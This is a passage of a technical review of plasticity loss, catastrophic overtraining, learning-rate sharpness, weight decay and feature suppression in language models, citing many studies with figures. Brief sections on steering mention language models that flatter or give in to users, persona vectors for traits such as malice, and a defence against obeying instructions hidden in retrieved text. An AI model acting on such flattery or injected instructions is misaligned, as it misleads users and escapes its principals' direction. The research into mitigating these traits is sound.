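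With this method, accuracy was higher on the 5,000th ImageNet task than on the first, and the loss of plasticity disappeared in the test with 100 classes. Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting plasticity requires adding a random component to gradient descent. But in their own experiments, a penalty on large weights, which adds no randomness, also kept the network improving for at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. Either way, premise 3 depends on the training method, since small changes to the method prevented most or all of the loss.

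In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) tested remedies for plasticity loss on networks that learn only from their own current behaviour. Several methods that had worked in other settings failed, and some did worse than no remedy. Methods they call "regenerative" helped consistently.

### Language models in eight languages

These experiments mostly trained small networks on images or simulated robots. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge tested language models on real text. They trained eight models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the table that turns tokens into vectors. Hernandez-Garcia also worked on both studies with Dohare.

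Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then on the same amount each of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian. The researchers repeated this 40-billion-token cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded its progress and discarded it. They chose Vietnamese because it is unlike the other languages, so the copy had to learn something new.

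They measured learning by the area under the curve (AUC) of the copy's loss on held-out Vietnamese text. If the loss falls early, the area is smaller than if it falls late, even when both copies finish at the same loss. They then compared the area after cycle k with the area after the first cycle:

change in percent = 100 × (AUC_k / AUC_1 − 1)

Every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The models with 5 and 12 million parameters slowed from the first cycle on, while the one with 83 million slowed only after the seventh. Larger models improved at first, presumably because they had learned something from other languages that helped with Vietnamese. The area shrank by 0.5% for the 53-million-parameter model and by more than 1.5% for the largest before the trend reversed.

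These effects are small. In the 27-million-parameter model, the area was about 2% smaller after pretraining on English than after pretraining on Japanese, so the choice of language mattered as much as many cycles of training. To locate the turning points, the researchers had to smooth the results and restrict the extra tests to points just after training on Chinese, German or Russian, which help about equally with Vietnamese.

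| Parameters (millions) | Turning point (blocks of 5 billion tokens) | Training tokens by then (billions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 6,100 |
| 12 | 6 | 30 | 2,500 |
| 27 | 16 | 80 | 2,900 |
| 39 | 18 | 90 | 2,300 |
| 53 | 54 | 270 | 5,000 |
| 83 | 54 | 270 | 3,200 |
| 106 | 62 | 310 | 2,900 |
| 314 | 118 | 590 | 1,900 |

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a power law to these turning points:

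T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

T is the number of blocks and P the number of parameters. Doubling the size of a model multiplies T by about 1.8, so the researchers conclude that increasing size brings diminishing returns. But the exponent was estimated from eight models with a standard error of 0.10, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.58 to 1.08. That interval includes 1, and with an exponent of 1, doubling the size would double the delay and returns wouldn't diminish.

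A model can also reach its turning point before it suffers a net loss. The 27-million-parameter model reached its turning point after about 80 billion tokens, but it didn't become slower at learning Vietnamese than it had been after the first cycle until 320 billion. The percentages compare each model with its own earlier state, so they don't show whether it lost plasticity in Lyle and colleagues' sense, which is doing worse than an untrained network.

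The three smallest models also eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese when they were trained on an unchanging mixture of all eight languages, so the decline didn't depend on switching between languages. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its starting point after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages were switched.

Two common explanations, dormant units and average weight size, did not account for the decline in learning. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became dormant. But in the 12-million-parameter model, the share of dormant units stopped rising early while learning kept getting worse. Average weight size rose in the 53-million-parameter model while learning was still improving, and it fell for a time in the 106-million-parameter model while learning was getting worse.

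### Extrapolating to the largest models

The formula predicts a turning point at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and at about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that this is consistent with earlier work on catastrophic overtraining, in which longer pretraining worsens the results of fine-tuning. For a model with a trillion parameters, the formula gives about 540 trillion tokens.

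That last figure is not a reliable forecast. It assumes that the power law holds for models 3,000 times larger than any in the study. Even if it does hold, the uncertainty in the exponent alone could make the figure wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The figure also assumes that every parameter is active for every token, which is not true of many large models, and that the training recipe doesn't matter. The study kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, whereas developers usually lower it toward the end of pretraining. It also used only one strength of weight decay, and *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) suggests that the strength matters.

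Research on image networks broadly agrees. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) reports that larger image networks lose less plasticity, but that even one large enough to fill a processor's memory still lost some. So there is reason to expect that very long training eventually makes large language models slower to learn too, but there is no usable estimate of when this would happen or whether developers would notice.

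### Long training or a narrow target?

Long training can make later learning slower, which supports premise 3, but a narrow target isn't necessarily the cause. Predicting text in eight languages is one of the broadest targets available, and the models trained on it still became slower to learn. In the ImageNet sequence, each target was narrow, but the target also changed 2,000 times, so the experiment can't show whether the slowdown came from narrow targets, changing targets or the length of training.

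Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, varied only the length of fine-tuning. They trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on worked mathematics solutions for either 2 or 32 passes through the data, then continued with reinforcement learning. After 32 passes, the model was slightly more accurate on a set of mathematics problems (15.8% against 15.2%), but its token entropy was only 0.024, compared with 0.184 after 2 passes. It then gained much less from reinforcement learning, so choosing between the two models by accuracy alone would have meant picking the worse starting point. Mixing the overtrained weights with those of the original model and resetting some neurons reversed much of the damage and restored the gains from reinforcement learning.

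To test the effect of a narrow target, researchers would have to hold the length of training fixed and vary only the target. Some image studies nearly do this. In *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) pretrained networks for 90 passes on the same photographs of living things, with coarser or finer labels. They then fine-tuned each network for another 90 passes to sort the photographs into 11 broad groups. As in the earlier work on label detail, finer labels helped, but only up to about 1,000 classes. Beyond that, the final error rose again. Randomly assigned labels did worst, so a more detailed target helps only if the details are meaningful.

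Their theory explains why coarse labels leave rarer features poorly learned. If a broad class has k subclasses, a feature found in only one appears about 1/k as often as one shared by all, so the network learns it about k times more slowly. The experiment is weak evidence about plasticity, though, because the later task used photographs of the same kind and the researchers measured final accuracy, not learning speed.

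Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, pretrained networks on the same ImageNet images with the 1,000 labels merged into as few as 5. They then fine-tuned the networks to identify 182 animal species in photographs from wildlife cameras, and tested them on cameras in new places. Cutting the labels to 232 lowered robustness only slightly, and cutting them to 37 lowered it no further, but robustness dropped again at 17. Even with 5 labels, the pretrained networks were much more robust than networks trained from scratch. The number of pretraining images mattered more than how finely the labels divided them. An extremely narrow target therefore did real but modest harm, though again to robustness and not to learning speed.

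*Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) tested a broader target by making a network predict extra random quantities while it learned a video game. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, this kept the network's representation more varied and raised its score. In complex games with frequent rewards, the extra predictions could interfere with learning. A broader target seems to help most when the original one provides very little to learn from.

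For language-model architectures, the clearest result on narrow training concerns learning from examples in the input, without any change to the weights. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) describes models that had to predict numbers from such examples. They could solve new problems only if they had been trained on enough different ones, and the threshold lay below about 33,000 problems. Longer training did not move the threshold. This is strong evidence that a narrow range of training tasks can limit what a model later learns from examples, but the mechanism may differ from the one that slows further training.

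One recent experiment counts against the idea that training toward a fixed target in itself harms later learning. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, trained pairs of identical copies of a small language model on a game in which the model answers A or B twice. One copy usually earned a reward for answering B and then A. The other received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. After 64 updates, both learned a new version of the game with different answer tokens. The copy with the consistent target learned faster in all eight pairs, by an average of 4 percentage points of expected reward.

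The paired copies in the first experiment had practised different answers, so Schulz ran a second experiment in which both copies trained on identical answers. Both received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards followed a rule. That copy later learned an unrelated three-step task faster in all 16 pairs, by an average of 8.7 points. In the first experiment, copies with a consistent target also learned faster than copies that had received no reward training, so the target had helped, and harm from training without one could not fully explain the difference between paired copies.

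In Schulz's experiment, rewarding one exact sequence of answers, which is about as narrow and fixed as a target can be, improved later learning. The benefit was small and uncertain when the new task rewarded the opposite sequence, where the harm should be greatest if fixed targets slow later learning. The training was also very short, and Schulz compared the narrow target only with an inconsistent one or none, not with a broader one. Nobody appears to have trained matched language models on narrow and broad targets for the same length of time and then compared how fast they learn something new.

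## Longer pretraining and worse results after fine-tuning

A language model's *general loss* is its average prediction error on ordinary text that it did not train on, and it usually keeps falling as pretraining continues. In several recent experiments, the model with the lowest general loss was not the best one after fine-tuning, contrary to what developers tend to assume.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tested whether longer pretraining leads to worse results after fine-tuning. They used OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, whose developers had published *checkpoints*, copies of the weights saved throughout a pretraining run of 3 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned these checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a collection of assistant dialogues, and chose the best learning rate (the step size of gradient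 descent) for each one.

Before fine-tuning, the later checkpoints were always better. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token one on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it did about as well as a checkpoint with 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining. Springer and colleagues use the term *catastrophic overtraining* for when pretraining a model beyond some point makes it worse after its weights are later modified. In OLMo-1B, that point was about 2.5 trillion tokens.

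When the same checkpoints were fine-tuned to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving the image scores but lowered scores on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no overtraining with up to 3 trillion tokens, but it may not have trained for long enough. If the threshold grows in proportion to model size, a model that large would reach it at about 17 trillion tokens, though nobody has shown that the threshold grows this way.

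### Adding noise to the weights

The OLMo-1B checkpoints all came from one run, so later checkpoints had a lower learning rate as well as more training tokens. To remove the difference in learning rate, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run.

They then added Gaussian noise, random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution, to each model's weights and measured its *perplexity* on general text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models with longer pretraining, a pattern they call *progressive sensitivity*. As pretraining grew longer, perplexity after the noise followed a U-shaped curve, falling while the model improved faster than its sensitivity rose, then rising once the added sensitivity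 outweighed the improvement. With more noise, the curve turned upward after less pretraining.

Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. When the researchers instead chose the best learning rate for each model, longer pretraining still eventually worsened general perplexity after fine-tuning on four of six datasets. On two of the six, it also worsened perplexity on the new task.

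*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) gives some independent support. It tests whether a small disturbance during fine-tuning makes two copies of a model reach different solutions, separated by a barrier of higher loss. By this measure, longer pretraining made checkpoints of MultiBERT, an older language model, less stable, and could do the same to OLMo. Longer pretraining had the opposite effect in small image models, which counts against Springer and colleagues' conjecture that progressive sensitivity is universal.

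### Why a better network can be more fragile

Springer and colleagues also analyse a network with two layers and no nonlinear units, where the effect can be calculated. Such a network learns one feature at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. In the simplest case, learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² from the loss. But if someone then adds noise of variance γ² to every weight, the feature also gives the noise something to disturb. In a network with d inputs and d outputs, this adds 2dγ²σ to the loss, so the net change is

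(2dγ² − σ)·σ

Learning the feature therefore helps only if σ is greater than 2dγ². Suppose a network has four features to learn, with strengths 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, and the noise makes 2dγ² equal to 1.5.

| Features learned | Loss without noise | Loss with noise | Increase from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.25 | 23.5 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 5.25 | 13.5 | 8.25 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 12.5 | 11.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 13.0 | 12.75 |
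| 4 | 0 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

The values in the second column fall from top to bottom, those in the third form a U shape, and those in the last show progressive sensitivity. With longer pretraining, the network has learned more that fine-tuning can damage. The weak features it learns last improve performance by less than the damage they expose it to reduces it, so results can get worse even though nothing has gone wrong in the network.

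Fine-tuning in this model changes the strength of each learned feature to whatever the new task requires, but it leaves unlearned features at zero. This is because a feature's strength is the product of two weights, one in each layer. If both are zero, a small change to either leaves the product at zero, so gradient descent never moves them.

Suppose a feature's ideal strength is 1 for the pretraining task and 3 for the new task. If pretraining stops before the network learns the feature, fine-tuning can't add it, so its strength stays at 0. This adds 1² = 1 to the loss on the old task and 3² = 9 to the loss on the new one. If pretraining continues until the network has learned the feature, fine-tuning moves its strength from 1 to 3, which adds (3 − 1)² = 4 to the loss on the old task and nothing to the loss on the new one. So longer pretraining makes the fine-tuned network worse at the old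 task and better at the new one.

Springer and colleagues prove that, in this setting, overtraining is inevitable if the new task differs enough from the old one and nothing limits how far the weights move. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained network delays overtraining but worsens performance on the new task. Their theorems about fine-tuning concern forgetting, meaning damage to the old task, and provide no reason to expect the network to become worse at learning.

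### Sharpness and learning-rate decay

The theory explains why sensitivity could rise with the number of tokens. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, instead attribute most of the rise to the learning rate. Developers usually lower this rate during pretraining, a practice called *learning-rate decay*, because doing so reduces the general loss.

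Their explanation depends on *sharpness*, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most (formally, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives). The earlier example, ½(100u² + v²), has a sharpness of 100. From the minimum, changing u by 0.1 raises this loss by 0.5, while changing v by 0.1 raises it by only 0.005. Fine-tuning moves a model's weights away from where pretraining left them, and a move of the same distance can damage old abilities far more in a sharp region than in a flat one.

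Gradient descent with learning rate η can settle only where the sharpness is below 2/η. In many networks, sharpness rises during training until it reaches about this limit, and then stays near it. Lowering the learning rate from 0.02 to 0.002 raises the limit from 100 to 1,000, which lets the model settle in a much sharper region. Rofin and colleagues note that nobody has definitively proved that large language models follow this rule, since developers train them with more complicated versions of gradient descent.

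Rofin and colleagues measured sharpness in the checkpoints of five language models. The most informative were SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and Apertus, with 8 billion, because their developers had held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. Sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point, as did how far fine-tuning rotated the model's representations. If the number of tokens alone drove the effect, forgetting should have grown steadily before the rate began to fall. But this is a correlation in one model, and the researchers concede that they "technically cannot claim causality".

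The two accounts overlap. Calculating exact sharpness takes too much computation for large models, so Rofin and colleagues estimated it by adding Gaussian noise to a model's weights and measuring how much its predictions changed. Springer and colleagues used nearly the same test. Both groups therefore find that late checkpoints are more sensitive to this noise, but they disagree about the cause.

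### Experiments that change the sharpness

Two other studies changed the pretraining recipe directly, which is better evidence than comparing checkpoints. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and never lowered the learning rate. The table compares their results with the best result from any schedule that lowered it. The fine-tuning score averages tests of instruction following, general knowledge and truthfulness.

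| Model pretrained without decay | General loss, compared with best decayed model | Score after fine-tuning, compared with best decayed model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.071 worse | 0.3 points better |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.127 worse | 1.1 points better |
| 1 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 0.048 worse | 0.7 points better |

In the first 1-billion-parameter comparison, the decayed models were two to three times as sharp as the undecayed ones, and sharper models tended to score lower after fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.71, from only a handful of schedules). The gains from skipping decay are small, but they appear in all three comparisons and reverse the order expected from general loss.

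Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, used *sharpness-aware minimisation*, a method that steers the weights toward flat regions. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the slope there, and uses that slope to update the original weights. In models with 60 million parameters, pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on computer code raised the general loss by about 0.5 after ordinary pretraining and by about 0.1 after sharpness-aware pretraining, although both models had learned the code equally well.

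The flatter model kept its advantage when Watts and colleagues compared models with equal general loss, so the advantage wasn't simply a result of learning less in pretraining. A higher peak learning rate and a shorter decay period also reduced forgetting. The shortest decay they tried, 5% of training, reduced forgetting the most, while 20% gave the lowest general loss.

The method roughly doubles the computation needed for each step, so they also tried using it only at the end of pretraining. They took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model that had already seen 4 trillion tokens and trained it with the method on another 50 billion. Before fine-tuning, it scored 42.9 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 43.2 for a model that finished with the standard recipe. It forgot 31% less than that model after fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on an instruction dataset,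 but no less on a music dataset. Springer also worked on this study, so it doesn't independently confirm his earlier one, though it supports Rofin and colleagues' emphasis on sharpness.

### Tokens or decay?

These interventions are strong evidence that learning-rate decay contributes to sharpness and that sharpness contributes to forgetting, but they don't rule out a separate effect of the number of tokens. Springer and colleagues' small models all finished with a learning rate of zero, yet the ones trained on more tokens were more sensitive. Watts and colleagues found that sharpness in the direction of fine-tuning grew with the number of tokens even when they used their method for reducing sharpness, though it grew more slowly.

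But neither result fully separates the effect of more training tokens from the effect of learning-rate decay. Both groups stretched the same learning-rate schedule over each run, so a run of 128 billion tokens spent 32 times as many steps at low learning rates as a run of 4 billion. Those extra steps may simply have given sharpness more time to rise.

A cleaner experiment would pretrain one model at a constant learning rate and save checkpoints after, say, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 trillion tokens. Researchers would make two copies of each checkpoint, one with no learning-rate decay and one with a decay of fixed length, then fine-tune them all in the same way. If forgetting grows with token count among the copies without decay, the number of tokens matters by itself. If only the decayed copies forget more, and by about the same amount at every checkpoint, Rofin and colleagues are right. SmolLM3's flat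 stretch before its decay is the closest thing to this test so far, and it supports their view.

### Forgetting more or learning less?

The other disagreement is about what overtrained models are bad at. Rofin and colleagues describe them as having shifted toward plasticity, which means they learn new material readily but lose old material in the process. This is the opposite of loss of plasticity. If this description is right, catastrophic overtraining is mainly a problem of retaining capabilities, and is little evidence that meeting a target too well damages later learning.

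Much of the evidence fits their description. In the image experiment, the new skill kept improving while common sense got worse, and in the linear theory, longer pretraining makes the new task easier to fit. But Springer and colleagues also found worse results on the new task in two of their six small-model experiments, after choosing the best learning rate for each model. The multilingual study also found that models became slower to learn Vietnamese at a constant learning rate, so learning-rate decay can't explain the slowdown.

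The usual measurements can't settle this. Rofin and colleagues report the loss on the fine-tuning examples themselves, which shows how well a model fits new material but not how well it handles new questions of the same kind. A low score on AlpacaEval could mean either that the model didn't learn to follow instructions well or that it forgot general knowledge it needed to answer them.

To distinguish lost plasticity from lost stability, researchers would have to fine-tune each checkpoint at its best learning rate and track two losses throughout, one on held-out examples of the new task and one on general text. If an overtrained model reaches a given new-task loss sooner, but with more damage to its general loss, it has become more plastic and less stable. If it needs more steps or never reaches that loss, even when its general loss is allowed to rise, it has lost plasticity. The new task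 should also share little with the model's old abilities, because otherwise forgetting would lower the new-task score too.

### Weight decay

Experiments on weight decay give more direct evidence about adaptability. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* compares models that differ only in the strength of weight decay during pretraining and measures how well they do on the new task after fine-tuning. The usual strength is 0.1. The last column is based on the average over six kinds of reasoning task.

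| Model | Pretraining tokens per parameter | Strength with lowest general loss | Strength with best results after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, the best fine-tuned model came from stronger weight decay than the strength that gave the lowest general loss. Only in the largest model was the same strength best for both. In the last row, general loss was 2.609 with a strength of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0, but the models trained with 0.3 and 1.0 both did noticeably better after fine-tuning than the one trained with 0.1. Higher weight decay kept its advantage when the researchers varied the learning rate in pretraining, and the learning rate, batch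 size and weight decay in fine-tuning.

Stronger weight decay also let probes identify the sentiment of a film review or the topic of a news article more accurately. A strength of 1.0 roughly halved the rank, or number of independent directions, of the matrices that determine which earlier tokens a model attends to. The models still adapted better, so a simpler internal structure doesn't always mean that a model has lost something it will need.

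All of these models were pretrained toward the same target, next-word prediction, but with different recipes. Developers commonly choose a recipe by its general loss, and that choice is itself a search toward a fixed target. It can favour a model that predicts text slightly better over one that would have learned more afterwards, and a developer who looks only at general loss won't notice. The differences aren't large, though, and models with better general loss usually did better after fine-tuning. The paper accepts that for very large models with long training, a much lower general loss may be worth more than extra plasticity.

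### Changing the path into fine-tuning

If overtraining had destroyed something in the model, a gentler start to fine-tuning shouldn't help much. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, tested this on OLMo-1B checkpoints from different stages of pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning switches abruptly from the old loss to the new one. *Loss smoothing* blends them:

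loss = (1 − α) · pretraining loss + α · fine-tuning loss

The number α rises steadily from 0 to 1 during the first part of fine-tuning, after which only the new loss remains.

Results got worse with longer pretraining when the switch was abrupt, as Springer and colleagues had found, but stayed level or improved with smoothing. On Tulu, one of the two instruction datasets, the best score came from the last checkpoint, which should have been the most overtrained. *Replay*, which mixes a constant share of pretraining data into fine-tuning, also reduced the decline.

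Both remedies show the model some of its old data again, so they could be reteaching what it had lost. That seems unlikely, because fine-tuning is so much shorter than a pretraining run of trillions of tokens. Probably the last checkpoint still had what the new task required, and the abrupt switch to fine-tuning caused most of the decline in performance.

Rofin and colleagues' results also suggest that the path taken during fine-tuning affects how much a model forgets. They fine-tuned four models with about 1 billion parameters each at several learning rates. When they compared runs that started from the same model, reached the same fine-tuning loss and differed only in learning rate, the models trained at higher rates had forgotten more and their representations had changed more.

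Patil and colleagues adapted a network from ImageNet to six other visual domains. Keeping the ImageNet loss in the mixture for only the first 5 to 25% of training recovered much of the ImageNet accuracy that an abrupt switch destroyed, and slightly improved accuracy on the new task. In a sequence of 100 small image tasks, however, smoothing the switch over the whole of each task made the network worse at the new task.

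### Replay can help the new task

Developers normally use replay to protect a model's old abilities. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that it can also improve the new ability being trained. They pretrained models with 150 million parameters on general web text and gave them only 4 million tokens of target data. The best share of replay improved results as much as having 1.87 times as much target data for instruction following, 1.49 times as much for mathematics and 1.09 times as much for code.

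Replay also helped larger models. With it, Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion parameters, improved by up to 4.5 percentage points at navigating websites, from 32.9% without replay, and by up to 2 points on questions in Basque. Kotha and Liang suggest that replay slightly reduces instability at the start of fine-tuning and keeps the model from fitting a small dataset too closely, neither of which involves restoring lost features.

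They also found large gains from putting the target material at the end of a single learning-rate schedule, where the rate decays, instead of starting fine-tuning afresh from a finished model. The gains were equivalent to having 2.8 to 9.9 times as much target data, depending on the domain. They therefore ask developers to publish checkpoints from before the decay, which is close to what Yano and colleagues recommend.

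### Early exposure to later data

The starting representation also matters. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained models in three stages. In the main example, a model with 135 million parameters trained on about 10 billion tokens of web text, then on texts about music, and finally on texts about chemistry. They varied how much of the music data the first stage included, from none to one full pass.

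In the music stage, each model trained until it stopped improving. All the models then predicted music texts about equally well, whether or not they had seen any earlier. After the chemistry stage, however, the models with more early exposure to music texts had kept more of their ability to predict them. A test given before the chemistry stage would have missed this difference. Experiments with other data sequences and with a 1-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

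When the total amount of music data was fixed, moving more of it into pretraining made the model worse at music immediately after the second stage, but better at retaining it after the third. Feng and colleagues report that the best split put some of the data in each stage.

They explain this with a linear network like the one that Springer and colleagues analysed (the two teams share members). Without early exposure to music, the network has no features specific to music when the second stage begins, and a feature that starts at zero stays there. The network can then learn music only by altering features that it also uses for other text, and the chemistry stage overwrites those features. A little music in pretraining gives the network separate features for music, which the chemistry data never activates and so never changes.

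In a real network, unlearned features are rarely at exactly zero, so later training could still develop them, perhaps slowly. The theory is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears for premise 3, that later training cannot easily restore what has been lost. But the experiments show that two models with the same score can differ in how well an ability survives further training, and that this difference can originate in pretraining.

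Mixing later material into pretraining also requires developers to know what that material will be, and under premise 4 they cannot know this. Replay and loss smoothing need only the old data or similar data. A flatter solution or stronger weight decay doesn't need any old data, but developers have to choose it before pretraining ends and accept a slightly worse general loss.

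## Suppressing features inside a model: effects on capability and robustness

In the experiments described so far, models lost features as a by-product of training. Developers also suppress features on purpose, for example to stop a model from flattering its users or relying on a misleading cue. *Feature suppression* is any deliberate step that removes a feature or keeps a model from using or learning it. Suppression can also remove other things the model has learned, depending partly on the geometry of its representations, because networks rarely keep one concept fully separate from the rest.

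### Removing a direction

Suppose v is a direction of length 1 that tracks an unwanted concept, and h is a layer's activity on some input. *Directional ablation* replaces h with

h' = h − (v·h)v

v·h measures how far h extends along v, so the subtraction leaves h with no component along v. A later layer could add a component along v again, so *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of models that give in to users, repeats the subtraction at every layer.

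Ablating v also weakens other concepts whose directions overlap with it. Let v = (1, 0), and let u = (0.6, 0.8) be the direction of a concept the developers want to keep. The cosine between them is 0.6. Ablation turns u into u' = (0, 0.8), which has 0.8 of the original length. A later layer that reads the concept along u gets only 0.64 of the original signal, because u·u' = 0.8 × 0.8. Small overlaps also add up. If ten mutually perpendicular directions each have a cosine of 0.3 with a concept, removing all ten leaves √(1 − 10 × 0.09), or about 0.32, of its length.

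Some overlap is unavoidable because of *superposition*, which means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions then can't all be perpendicular. Researchers often look for these features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a long list. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, used a list of 8,192 features, with 64 active for each token. If feature j has activation z_j and direction d_j, they suppress a set of features S by subtracting its contribution:

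h' = h − Σ z_j d_j, summed over the features j in S

This takes away only what the autoencoder attributes to those features. Directional ablation removes everything along v, including whatever other concepts contributed there.

Suppressing a concept's direction mostly puts related concepts at risk, because in a layer with thousands of dimensions it barely overlaps with a randomly chosen direction. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), removing a concept's own direction reduced the measured separation of that concept by 66% on average, excluding cases where separation didn't fall at all. Removing random directions had only the effect expected by chance.

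*Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) reports tests of three methods for erasing "cat" from an image generator. The table gives the percentage of generated pictures in which a separate model recognised the requested subject.

| Erasure method | Cat | Lynx | Tiger | Panther | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 94 | 100 | 84 | 100 |
| UCE | 47 | 69 | 90 | 68 | 100 |
| ESD | 14 | 75 | 94 | 42 | 100 |
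| Receler | 5 | 12 | 27 | 15 | 100 |

The method that erased cats most thoroughly also nearly erased lynxes and panthers, and none of the methods affected houses. These methods are more complicated than a projection, but overlapping directions would produce this pattern.

Developers can tilt the direction they remove so that it avoids concepts they want to keep. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) does this for image generators, using a bank of concepts to protect. But if two concepts overlap, a projection can't remove all of one without removing some of the other. In the example with v and u, the extreme version of this method removes only the part of v that is perpendicular to u. This leaves u intact, but v keeps 0.6 of its length, which is the part it shares with u.

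### Switching features off while the model runs

The simplest interventions don't change the model's weights. Developers either ablate a feature each time the model runs or *steer* the model by adding a multiple of a direction to its activity. To suppress a concept, they use a negative multiple of its direction. They often check for side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

Moderate steering can reduce capability only slightly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found a drop of a couple of percentage points on MMLU, though text quality fell at high strengths. Other methods can cause much larger losses. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the unsteered model scored about 82% on MMLU. Steering it toward honesty lowered that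 score by about 3 points with the gentlest method and by about 13 and 16 points with two others. At higher strengths, one method pushed accuracy in one of the tests below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

A model can score lower without losing knowledge. *CounterSteer* (2026) uses steering to suppress a model's tendency to obey instructions hidden in retrieved text, and applies the steering only to that text. MMLU accuracy stayed at 81.4% when the questions were outside the steered text, but fell from 81.0% to 70.2% when they were inside it. The model still understood the questions. About half of the losses came from poor comparison of the later answer options, and the rest came from loops in which the model repeatedly quoted text until it ran out of space.

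*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, testing 23 methods on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The tests mostly made the models express a concept, so the results bear only indirectly on suppression. Stronger steering generally had larger side effects. No steering method made a model express the concept more strongly than a written instruction did without also doing more damage elsewhere, averaged over eleven measures. Weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores, and steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed those gains. Overlap between concepts explains this better than general disruption does.

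Suppression can also fail. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), ablating a single autoencoder feature rarely changed the associated behaviour, because other features carried it too. Ablating a set of features can work. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), a model learned a task from examples in its prompt. Ablating nine selected features cut its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Ablating more features is therefore more likely to suppress the target behaviour, but also more likely to affect useful ones.

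### Steering during fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced *persona vectors*, which are directions in a model's activity that correspond to character traits such as malice, flattery or a tendency to make things up. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) describes how to compute one. The model answers questions under a prompt that asks for the trait and again under a neutral prompt. The vector is the model's average activity during the answers that show the trait, minus its average activity during the neutral answers.

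*Preventative steering* adds this vector during fine-tuning and takes it away afterwards. It may seem odd to push a model toward malice to keep it from becoming malicious, but a small calculation shows why it can work. Let b be the strength of the trait that the weights produce, starting at 0, and suppose the training data call for a strength of 1. If the vector supplies a strength of ε, the loss is

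½(b + ε − 1)²

Without the vector, b rises from 0 to 1. With ε = 1, the loss is already zero, so b stays at 0 and the trait is absent once the vector is removed. With ε = 2, b falls to −1 because training has to cancel the excess. If the model already has the trait, so that b starts at 1, then b falls to 0 with ε = 1.

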